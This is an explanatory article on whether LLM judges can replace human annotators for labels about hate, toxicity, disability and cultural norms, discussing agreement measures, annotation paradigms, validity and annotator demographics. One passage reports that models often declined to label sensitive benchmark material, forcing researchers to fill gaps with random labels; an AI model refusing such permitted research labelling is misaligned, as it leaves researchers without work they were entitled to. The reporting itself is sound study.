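# When automated judges can replace human annotators on questions of identity, harm and social norms

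## Automated judges, human annotation and the tasks in dispute

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Researchers and companies now use LLMs to label or score texts, a job that people used to do. For example, an LLM might label a social media post as hateful or harmless, or grade a chatbot's reply for safety. An LLM prompted to do this work is called an LLM judge. The person it replaces is called an annotator, who may be a crowd worker paid by the item, an expert, or a member of the group that the text is about.

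For many labels, evaluating an automated judge only requires checking whether it labels correctly. This is harder for labels about identity, harm or social norms because people disagree about what counts as correct, and their views sometimes depend on who they are.

### How a judge produces a label

The researcher puts an item, such as a comment, a summary or a pair of chatbot replies, into a prompt with the annotation guidelines. These are the written instructions and definitions that annotators or judges have to apply. The prompt also specifies the form of the answer, for instance "hateful" or "not hateful", or a number from 1 to 7. The model writes its answer, and a short program extracts the label. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe the general form of a judge, which takes a type of evaluation (one item at a time, a pair, or a list), the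 criteria, the item and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a result and may add an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

Researchers decide how much the guidelines contain. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave judges of toxicity three different prompts. The shortest contained only an instruction and the rating scale. The middle one added detail and three examples, and the longest explained the points of the scale and set out a step-by-step reasoning procedure. Usually nobody trains the model for the particular task, so its judgments on whatever the guidelines leave open depend on its general training. That may happen even where the guidelines are explicit. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models often used their own interpretation of a criterion although the prompt defined it.

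Human annotation starts from guidelines too. Several annotators label each item separately, and the researcher combines their answers, by majority vote or by averaging, into a gold label, the single label treated as correct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, for example, collected 15 human ratings of toxicity for each sentence and took the mean. Aggregating reduces the effect of careless ratings, but it also hides how much the annotators disagreed. A mean of 4 on a seven-point scale may come from fifteen people who all found the sentence middling, or from two groups near opposite ends of the scale, and an automated judge that answers "4" is scored as fully correct in both cases.

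### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same labels, usually corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The same measures can compare an automated judge with a person. Without the correction, they can make a judge look much better than it is. In an invented example, an annotator and a judge each label two sets of 100 comments as hateful or not. Hateful comments are rare in the first set and make up half of the second.

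| | Hateful comments rare | Hateful comments common |
|---|---|---|
| Both label it hateful | 2 | 42 |
| Only the annotator does | 8 | 8 |
| Only the judge does | 8 | 8 |
| Neither does | 82 | 42 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

Raw agreement is 84% both times. Yet in the first set the judge found only 2 of the 10 comments that the annotator thought hateful. Cohen's kappa exposes the difference by asking how much agreement would arise if the two had handed out their labels independently, each keeping to their own overall rates. In the first set each uses "hateful" 10% of the time, so they would coincide on "hateful" in 0.10 × 0.10 of cases and on "not hateful" in 0.90 × 0.90, which makes 0.82 together. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

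κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and allows for missing labels. Both measures have weighted versions that treat small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio think weighted coefficients are often the better choice, but warn that they are even harder to interpret.

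Raw agreement can mislead in real data as well as in invented tables. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess chatbot replies in English and in five translations. One judge, Command-A, assessed whether the chatbot had refused to help with questions about regulated advice and automated decisions. Its verdicts matched across languages 99.89% of the time, but its alpha was 0.00. Almost no reply was a refusal, so a judge that always answered "no" would have done as well. These items therefore give little basis for distinguishing a good judge from a useless one, and the alpha of zero does not prove that Command-A was bad at spotting refusals. This is a reason to report both figures, as the paper does.

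### What makes a task human-sensitive

A human-sensitive task is a labelling task about identity, harm or social norms, where the right answer depends partly on people's own judgement.

Many communities have reclaimed slurs that others once used against them, as when a Black user greets a friend online with the n-word. Whether such a post is hateful depends on who is speaking, to whom, and how members of the community hear it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 annotators, each from a community that had reclaimed the slur in question, to judge 100 posts per slur. Agreement among the annotators was low, with an alpha of 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

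*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) collected toxicity ratings of a social media comment to the effect that autism is a gift because it makes people smart. Disabled people rated the comment, which is a compliment at face value, 9.67 out of 10, and GPT-4 rated it 3.80. Chatbots also produce language of this sort. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites focus groups in which disabled participants found the output of language models subtly offensive and reductive.

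*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on situations governed by taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness. For example, when a taxi driver in Iran waves away the fare, the passenger should insist on paying rather than offer warm thanks and get out. A general-purpose politeness classifier rated 84.5% of the model's replies as polite, but only 41.7% followed Persian custom.

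Compare the task of deciding whether an answer to an exam question is correct when the verified answer is in the prompt. Nobody's background matters much here, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff found judges 96.5% accurate on average. (That figure is a little generous, since for most of the 600 items the near-unanimous vote of the judges themselves served as the correct label.)

The subject of a task does not determine whether an automated judge can replace human annotators. Gohari Sadr and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, and gave it a written statement of what custom required in each scene. In a check of 50 replies, it agreed with human labels 94% of the time. The judge had little more to do than compare each reply with the written expectation. Human judgement was needed earlier, when the researchers drew the expectations from the literature on taarof and five native speakers reviewed them.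 Native speakers did not fully agree even with these expectations. Those who played the scenes themselves met them 81.8% of the time where taarof was called for.

### From crowd workers to current judges

Support for replacing annotators grew quickly after *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Both received the same written instructions. The tasks, based on 6,183 tweets and news articles, were to identify whether a text was relevant to a subject, what its topic was, which side it took and how it framed the issue. ChatGPT was more accurate by about 25 percentage points on average and cost less than a third of a cent per label, roughly a thirtieth of the price of the workers.

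Two details limit how far this result applies to human-sensitive tasks. The study measured accuracy as agreement with trained research assistants, and it counted only texts on which both assistants had agreed, which excluded the contested ones. It also reports higher "intercoder agreement" for ChatGPT (91% to 97%) than for the trained assistants (79%) or the crowd workers (56%), but the ChatGPT figure compares two runs of the same model. That is a useful measure of the model's consistency, but it differs from agreement between two people working independently.

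Researchers adopted LLM judges quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on systems that generate text. The share using LLM judges rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against people.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest early check in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection they assembled from 20 existing datasets with human labels, and used the original annotator instructions as prompts wherever these survived. Agreement varied widely by task. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.84 on choosing which of two replies better followed an instruction. On checking summaries against their sources, it scored 0.72, while a single human rater scored 0.74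 against the combined human label. On DICES-990, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, it scored −0.24.

Scores on toxicity and safety were low partly because models often declined to label sensitive material, and the researchers filled the gaps with random labels. Random labels pull kappa towards zero but cannot by themselves push it well below zero. The low human agreement on DICES-990 matters just as much. One rater's agreement with the combined label was only 0.27, so the target itself was unclear. Bavaresco and colleagues concluded that anyone using a judge should first validate it against human labels for the specific task.

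Later results are more favorable to automated judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with a range of prompts and scales. The models' average ratings of sentiment and toxicity differed from the human average by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. On toxicity, they came far closer to human ratings than Perspective, a widely used automatic classifier, which was off by 0.82. Toxicity was still harder to judge than sentiment. Human annotators agreed on it less (alpha 0.68, against 0.86 for sentiment), and 83% of the toxicity judges missed the human mean by more than half a point on the typical item, against 3% of the sentiment judges. These errors are still small, but the human mean came from a representative sample of the public, so closeness to it doesn't show how closely a judge would match any smaller group.

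Other recent work finds patterns in judges' errors. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge matched 86.4% of human labels on machine-written text, and its most common error was to call harmless text hateful. *StereoTales* (2026) finds a moderate correlation (r = 0.64) between human and model ratings of how harmful various stereotypes are. Models from American, European and Chinese companies differ from humans on the same attributes, so adding a second judge from another company would probably not correct the differences. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found judges more reliable on violent content than on regulated advice, and least reliable on whether a reply was culturally sensitive.

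### The argument for keeping annotators

The argument that the rest of the discussion turns on runs as follows.

1. Given clear annotation guidelines, an LLM judge can apply them about as well as human annotators do.
2. Applying the guidelines well is not the same as judging as the people concerned would judge, because the same guidelines admit more than one reading.
3. On a human-sensitive task, the right label depends partly on how the people concerned would judge.
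4. Therefore people should go on annotating human-sensitive tasks.

The first premise is a concession, which strengthens the argument because better models would not refute it. The evidence for it is good where the label is tightly defined. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a judge and an annotator sorted 720 model responses by whether they favoured a privileged candidate, a marginalised one or neither. They agreed on 711 (kappa 0.978), though the study used only one annotator. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used six annotators to check whether chatbot replies broke stated rules. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the annotators, and 0.76 between annotators.

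The most direct evidence for the second premise comes from human raters. Phutane and colleagues gave 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled participants the same definitions of toxicity and ableism (prejudice against disabled people), then had them rate comments aimed at disabled people. Disabled participants gave the ableist comments a mean toxicity of 7.07, while non-disabled participants gave them 6.01. The two groups read the same definitions differently, so even a judge that applied the definitions faultlessly would have to adopt some reading that their wording does not determine. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) accordingly ask people who build judges to state whose values their criteria embed, as part of a checklist called *LLJ Cards*.

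The same study is weaker evidence about the models. Three of the four it tested gave toxicity ratings statistically indistinguishable from those of non-disabled people, so they seem to reproduce that group's judgments. But the models, unlike the participants, received no definitions, which may explain some of the difference between their ratings and those of disabled people.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the annotators a project would actually use judge as the people concerned would, or at least come closer than the automated judge does. Those who favour replacement deny this, pointing out that human annotators are inconsistent, expensive and often unrepresentative of the group in question. A crowd worker from outside the group who reads the guidelines has the same defect as the judge described in the second premise. If members of a community disagree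 as much as Chance and colleagues found, there may also be no single judgement of "the people concerned" for anyone to match. A fair comparison would therefore be between the judge and the annotators a project can afford. A replacement test roughly does this by checking whether a judge performs about as well as one more human annotator.

Phutane and colleagues' figures lend this some support. GPT-4, Claude and Llama rated the ableist comments at 6.28, 6.50 and 6.91 for toxicity. All three were closer to the disabled participants' 7.07 than the non-disabled participants were, and only Gemini, at 5.32, was further off. A project that replaced GPT-4 with a panel of non-disabled annotators might have paid more for an average further from the disabled participants' rating. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* defends its judge with a different argument, that a known error rate across many items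 gives a more general result than perfect labels on a few.

However, an average can be accurate even when individual labels are wrong. GPT-4's toxicity ratings of the ableist comments had a correlation of only 0.36 with disabled people's ratings, and the two differed most on remarks that sound kind, like the one about autism. Labeling more items does not reduce errors of this kind.

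## Deciding what the label is meant to measure

GPT-4 rated the comment about autism far less toxic than disabled people did. This gap is an error only if the researcher wanted the rating to measure how disabled people judge the comment. A moderator enforcing a ban on slurs and threats would want a low score. Researchers therefore have to decide what a label measures before they can tell whether an annotator or automated judge got it right.

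A label can measure whether content breaks a written rule, how a given population judges the content, or whether the content has a feature the researcher can describe. The label "hateful" could measure any of these.

### One comment under three targets

Suppose a town's online forum carries news of a planned group home for disabled adults, and a resident comments, "I'm sure they're lovely people, but they'd be happier with their own kind." The forum's rule bans slurs, threats and calls for violence. The comment contains none of these, so a moderator should label it "allowed".

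A researcher wants to know how disabled people in the town judge the same comment. If 14 people in a sample of 20 call it hateful, the correct label is "hateful to 70%", or just "hateful" if the project accepts only one answer. A linguist is collecting comments which propose that a group should live apart from everyone else. The comment politely proposes this, so the linguist should label that feature "present", while a colleague who collects insults should label insults "absent".

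The labels also change for different reasons. If the forum adds calls for segregation to its rule, the comment becomes a violation even though nobody's opinion of it has changed. If the researcher samples people who live next to the site, the 70% may fall to 20% while the rule stays the same. The linguist's label changes only if the linguist redefines the feature.

Judges can miss differences between criteria even when the prompt spells them out. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four models the same texts under separate criteria, including whether the author has a harmful intention and whether the text itself contains usable instructions for harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe by the first criterion but safe by the second, because it asks for instructions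 without supplying any. On a collection of real chatbot conversations, the models matched the original all-purpose safety labels 90% to 94% of the time. But when the intention and instruction criteria called for different labels, the models got both right in only 6% to 17% of cases. Tossing a coin for each label would have got both right 25% of the time. The models seem to have based both answers on a general impression of harmfulness.

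GPT-4.1 scored each text in this test on six features, and a formula turned the scores into reference labels. In a check of 200 texts, the majority of five human annotators agreed with those labels 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the criterion, so some of the failures may be mistakes in the reference labels. Stronger models than these four also now exist. But the test is easy to repeat. A researcher can check whether a judge is applying a rule by changing the rule and seeing whether the judge's labels change to match.

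### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

What a label is meant to measure determines what to ask annotators for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of asking. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines set out a single belief about, say, what hate speech is, and annotators apply it whatever they think themselves. This suits labels that measure whether a text breaks a written rule or has a defined feature. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, as in a survey. This suits labels that measure the judgement of a population, provided that the annotators come from it.

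To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement among more than two annotators, corrected for chance.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
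| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines brought annotators with varied views close to a single interpretation. But annotators who received the short definition agreed as little as those who gave their personal feelings, and they disagreed on much the same posts. Putting a one-sentence definition of hate speech in a judge's prompt probably doesn't establish a single interpretation either.

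Low agreement also means something different in each case. Under prescriptive annotation, it means that the annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Under descriptive annotation, a kappa of 0.20 may accurately reflect divided opinion, and revising the instructions to raise it would hide the disagreement the survey was meant to find. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) accordingly suggests a looser definition of hate for descriptive work than for a moderation system. Röttger and colleagues argue that failing to choose between the two approaches is worse than choosing either. Much of the field had not chosen, and its datasets neither represent a range of views nor encode a policy. An automated judge's agreement with such labels is therefore hard to interpret.

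### Asking about the facts and asking about the rule

Labelling a comment's features may be a convenient way to determine whether it breaks a rule. If a rule bans threats and obscene language, annotators could mark whether each is present, and a program could work out whether the comment breaks the rule. An automated judge prompted with a checklist would work in the same way. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this method gives the same answers as asking people directly whether a rule has been broken.

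The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code banned three features. The forum guidelines, for instance, banned negative comments about sensitive characteristics such as race or religion, threats, and obscene language. The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each code and recruited 3,373 people through Mechanical Turk. In the factual condition, participants marked which of the three features were present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any marked feature as a violation. In the normative condition, participants read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision. In each condition, twenty people labelled each item.

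People found fewer violations when asked about the rule, although logically the two procedures should agree. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. For individual items, the two procedures gave significantly different results on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, including 63% of the meals that people found hard to classify.

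Participants in the normative condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so the difference does not arise only because a single careless mark in the factual condition produces a violation. Context does not fully explain it either. Another group marked features after learning what the question was for, such as whether a comment was "respectful", and their labels still differed from the normative ones. For comments, the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone, whereas a wrong description harms nobody.

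The authors call their factual condition "descriptive", but Röttger and colleagues use the word differently. The authors point out that even the prescriptive group in the Twitter experiment answered what they would call a factual question, because those annotators decided whether a post met a definition, not whether it broke a policy. Detailed guidelines can thus produce the wrong label if annotators use them to decide whether a post is hate speech when the decision at stake is whether to remove it.

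The image and text classifiers that Balagopalan and colleagues trained on factual labels flagged too many violations, and they lost as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of their training labels had been corrupted. The evidence is less direct for LLM judges, which are seldom trained on such labels. The experiment did not test whether an LLM becomes more lenient when the question changes from facts to rules. The difference in labels was also among the smallest for comments, the setting nearest to a human-sensitive task. Still, it is an easy precaution to ask the judge the question that the decision depends on, and to validate its answers against those of people who were asked the same question.

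### Agreement and validity

A measure is valid if it captures the concept it names, and reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. A judge that labels every comment about disability "harmless" is perfectly reliable but not valid, because it gives harmful comments the same label.

Measurement theory, which grew out of psychology and political science, separates the steps at which validity can fail. People mean many things by "hateful". The researcher picks one as the definition, turns it into a prompt or questionnaire, and obtains scores. The scores are valid if they reflect the definition, but the definition may be narrower than what readers take the published label to mean.

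Chehbouni and colleagues use this framework in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* to argue that high agreement with human labels does not establish a judge's validity. Early work mostly defended judges by showing that their scores correlate with human scores. Such a correlation, known as convergent validity, supports the validity of a new measure only if the accepted measure is itself valid. Reviews of human evaluation have found missing definitions, vague instructions and little consistency between studies, which gives reason to doubt that the human scores are valid. Researchers have also compared judges with people who did a different task. In SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries, annotators scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Researchers later gave judges other definitions of fluency and scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, often showing them one summary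 at a time.

LLM judges tend to agree with one another more than people do. For contested concepts such as hate speech, a researcher who treats agreement as the measure of quality will therefore prefer the judges, and lose the disagreement that would have shown that the concept is contested.

This argument applies to human annotators too. If human labels may be invalid, a judge that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, support this point with classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, 13 language models and 165 crowd workers labelled texts from the same sets using the same codebooks. In the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other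 seven tasks, the researchers' average was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. In the more reliable tasks, models matched a researcher's label 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed with each other, and 66% when they did not. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that label quality alone gives little reason to prefer human coders, even attentive ones.

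That conclusion is sound for tasks like those in the study, such as spotting fiscal policy or negative campaigning. It is less well supported for human-sensitive tasks, because the three coders were doctoral students trained in one discipline, and coders with similar backgrounds can agree with a model on a reading that another group would reject. The study is good evidence that models apply a codebook about as well as such coders do, but those who argue for keeping annotators already accept this.

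The case against treating human labels as the standard also depends on the target, and is strongest for describable features and weakest for a population's judgement. If the target is how disabled people judge a comment, an attentive answer from a disabled person is part of what the researcher wants to measure. Careless answers and a skewed sample can still distort the result, but the whole population cannot be wrong while an automated judge is right. If the target is a forum's rule, a ruling by whoever has authority over the rule is likewise part of what is being measured. Every annotator can be wrong and the judge right only when the target is a describable feature, as when people overlook a threat in a long post.

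Besides agreement, a judge's response to edits can also be evidence of its validity. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) require a valid judge to change its verdict when, and only when, an edit alters the concept being measured. They edited scientific claims and had seven judges decide whether each claim went beyond its evidence. The judges kept their verdict in 94.5% of cases where they should have, but changed it in only 31.9% of cases where they should have. They would have scored well on robustness tests that only reword the text.

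Nobody should apply those figures to hate speech, but the method would transfer. A researcher could take a post containing a reclaimed slur, keep the wording, and change the speaker from a friend within the community to a hostile stranger. Someone then has to decide whether the correct label changes too. Chen and colleagues left the equivalent decision to human annotators, because a model that set the standard would be tested against its own answers. For a reclaimed slur, members of the community should make that decision.

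### Why guidelines leave labels open

In practice, guidelines don't settle every case in advance, because their terms are vague, the items lack context, and their writers foresee only some of the hard cases.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) separates two problems with words like "harmful". The word is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is also vague, because even after the guidelines specify emotional harm, it is unclear how much distress is enough. A judge asked for a single label has to resolve both problems, but its output doesn't show that it has done so.

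Different judges resolve them differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 rules from the constitution, the written principles Anthropic has used to train its Claude models. Five open models decided whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for a rule about equality and protection against discrimination, the figure was over 85%. These figures count conversations with even a single dissenter, and some of the disagreement was probably about whether a rule about equality applied to an ordinary chat at all. The models usually read rules broadly, but most of them gave a narrow reading to a rule against toxicity and racism and to another against offending non-Western cultural traditions.

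He and colleagues could reduce the disagreement by telling all five models to follow the same principle of interpretation, such as reading every rule narrowly. The labels become more consistent because the models share a reading, but that reading may still be wrong.

Longer guidelines can also cause problems, because several principles may apply to the same item. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compares ways of combining the principles in a constitution, such as taking a majority vote among them, ranking them in a fixed order of priority, or letting an LLM weigh them. The text stays the same, so disagreement between these methods measures how much it leaves unspecified. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) report in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* that the methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time.

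Missing context is harder to fix because better wording cannot supply it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites research in which listeners heard "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" as neutral or abusive depending on the tone of voice. A transcript omits the tone, and a scraped post may not show who wrote it. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of moderation for images with text, excludes cases that depend on unsupported assumptions about intent, identity or a user's history. This keeps its labels defensible, but a judge's score on the remaining cases doesn't measure how well it handles reclaimed slurs, whose meaning depends on who is speaking.

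The authors' choice of cases matters as well. Dong and colleagues measure the ambiguity of a policy by asking a varied group of raters whether it permits each of a set of cases. If a share x of the raters think that it does, the disagreement over that case is

d = 4x(1 − x)

and the policy's score is the average over all cases. When 15 of 30 raters think the policy permits something, d is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. When 27 do, d is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. They applied the measure to 20 campus speech policies and 20 real controversies, with 30 American adults per policy, balanced between Republicans, Democrats and independents. Simply asking a model how ambiguous each policy was predicted the human disagreement poorly. Simulating raters with a model did better, with a rank correlation of 0.48, which is still only moderate.

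Dong and colleagues stress that the score holds only for the chosen cases and raters. A policy may look clear on twenty disputes about visiting speakers but prove unclear on the comment about the group home. The worked examples in annotation guidelines have the same weakness, because guideline writers illustrate the difficulties they have thought of, and a group whose experience they do not share is likely to raise others.

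Many guidelines have avoidable defects. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, searched 3,233 papers from language-technology conferences held between 2020 and 2022. Of the 677 that involved human evaluation, 202 had published their guidelines. Trained annotators found at least one defect in 77% of the guidelines collected, most often an ambiguous task definition or an unclear rating scale. One set of instructions for choosing the better of two image captions asked for both descriptive and prescriptive annotation, by telling annotators to use their "subjective judgement" and then listing the qualities that a better caption must have.

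These were guidelines for rating generated text, and Ruan and colleagues did not measure how much the defects changed people's labels. Nakamura and colleagues measured this for one task by rewriting a codebook for identifying references to an adversary's domestic politics. The new version had clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and advice on mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, though two small ones did worse with the longer codebook. Clearer instructions can therefore remove much apparent disagreement. But the coders were still far from unanimous after the revision, and Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing the remaining unclear texts into a category can raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

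### When one reading is what is wanted

Where a body has the authority to set a rule, differences in how people interpret it are a defect. Two users who post the same sentence should get the same treatment, whatever the moderator privately thinks of it. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines make the chosen belief visible, so people can challenge it. They can't do that with the unstated views of a hundred crowd workers. Even Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who are wary of leaving interpretation to models, accept that a model often has to settle on one meaning to be useful.

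Automation is well suited to this work. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small model trained to apply whatever policy it is given. Its developers rewrote vague policies until labels under each reached at least 0.9 agreement. They recommend replacing a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" with a ban on calls for violence that defines violence and lists the groups. They also trained the model on policies that contradict each other about the same content, so that it could succeed only by following the text. This addresses the failure that Zhang and colleagues observed. Human annotators may also do worse than models. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, crowd workers agreed with the trained coders less than the models did.

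Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous proposals did not win more support across the opposing camps in four online consultations, three on Austrian climate policy and one on ride-hailing in Taiwan. This result does not support the common defence of vague rules, that people who disagree can all accept them. It is tentative because the ambiguity scores came from simulated raters.

A precise rule may cover less than its name suggests. A ban on calls for violence permits the comment about the group home, so a judge that labels the comment "allowed" has applied the rule correctly. It would be a mistake, however, to report the share of "allowed" labels as the share of comments that are not hateful. A project can avoid this mistake by naming each label after what it measures, such as "breaks rule 4", and checking the judge against the people or text that define that target.

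| Target | What the judge has to match | Is agreement with the guideline authors enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether content breaks a written rule | The reading of the body that set the rule, including its rulings on hard cases | Yes, if the authors speak for that body and answered the same question about violation as the judge |
| How a population judges content | The range of answers that members of that population give | No, because the authors may read the content differently from the population |
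| Whether content has a describable feature | The definition of the feature, as careful readers apply it | Usually, if the definition settles the case and the necessary context is available; independent readers can catch what the authors overlooked |

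## Choosing annotators and reading their disagreement

When a label is meant to measure how a population judges content, the annotators are a sample of that population, and a different sample may produce a different label. Researchers therefore have to decide whom to ask and then work out why the answers differ.

### How labels vary with the annotator

Early datasets of toxic language usually kept one label per text, combined from a few annotators' ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested what this practice hides by asking 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were ordinary remarks in African American English, and five contained swear words not aimed at anyone. Participants also answered questionnaires about their attitudes, including a standard scale of racist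 beliefs.

Beliefs predicted the ratings better than race did. The higher people scored on racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (r = −0.57), and conservatives found them less racist than liberals did (r = −0.44). Black participants rated these posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. The people most lenient towards anti-Black posts were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, so a researcher can't correct for such annotators by moving all their scores up or down.

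Sap and colleagues' first study used only fifteen hand-picked posts, so they ran a second that resembled ordinary dataset work. In it, 173 annotators rated 571 posts. Each post received six ratings, two each from white conservatives, white liberals and Black annotators. Annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Most projects collect three to five labels per item, but the larger set, DICES-990, has 60 to 70 ratings per conversation from annotators in India and the United States. For the smaller set, DICES-350, the researchers recruited 123 Americans across age and ethnic groups, who each rated all 350 conversations. Each rating consisted of 16 questions about harm, bias,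 misinformation and similar concerns, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. The researchers then removed 19 annotators for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

The company's trust and safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse on 4%. The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so their label is close to a ruling on a written policy, and the disagreement doesn't show that either group was mistaken. A judge validated against one group could look poor against the other.

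By then *human label variation* had become a name for such differences. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed the term to cover genuine disagreement, subjectivity and items with more than one plausible answer, and argued that researchers should stop discarding this variation.

Newer studies recruit annotators by demographic group from the start. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The annotators came in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The groups differed little on average. A randomly chosen Black annotator had a 57% chance of giving a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen white annotator, where 50% would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the chance was 55%.

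The differences on some images were larger than these modest averages suggest. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 that the other panel would probably have passed as safe. That is around 6%, and the share would be lower for ordinary content because the researchers had favoured images on which earlier annotators disagreed.

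The direction of the difference also depends on the group. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected six labels for each of 6,822 short posts about eight groups, three from members of the group and three from outsiders. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders mostly saw harm where members did not, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but they tended to miss harm in posts about Asian people. So a project can't correct outsiders' labels just by applying a stricter standard.

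The 27.5% figure needs careful interpretation because panels can disagree by chance. Suppose 70% of both members and outsiders would call a certain post toxic. Two panels of three people would still reach opposite majority verdicts 34% of the time. The better evidence for a group difference is that the disagreements lean consistently in one direction for a given group.

### What a majority vote removes

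Imagine that 100 people label two comments, 80 of them from group A and 20 from group B.

| | Group A: "harmful" | Group B: "harmful" | Pooled rate | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 32% | Not harmful |
| Second comment | 26 of 80 (33%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32% | Not harmful |

Across both groups, (16 + 16) / 100 = 32% of annotators call the first comment harmful, so the majority label is "not harmful". The second comment gets the same rate and label, although the groups agree about it. An LLM judge that answers "not harmful" is marked correct on both comments, even though four in five members of group B call the first one harmful.

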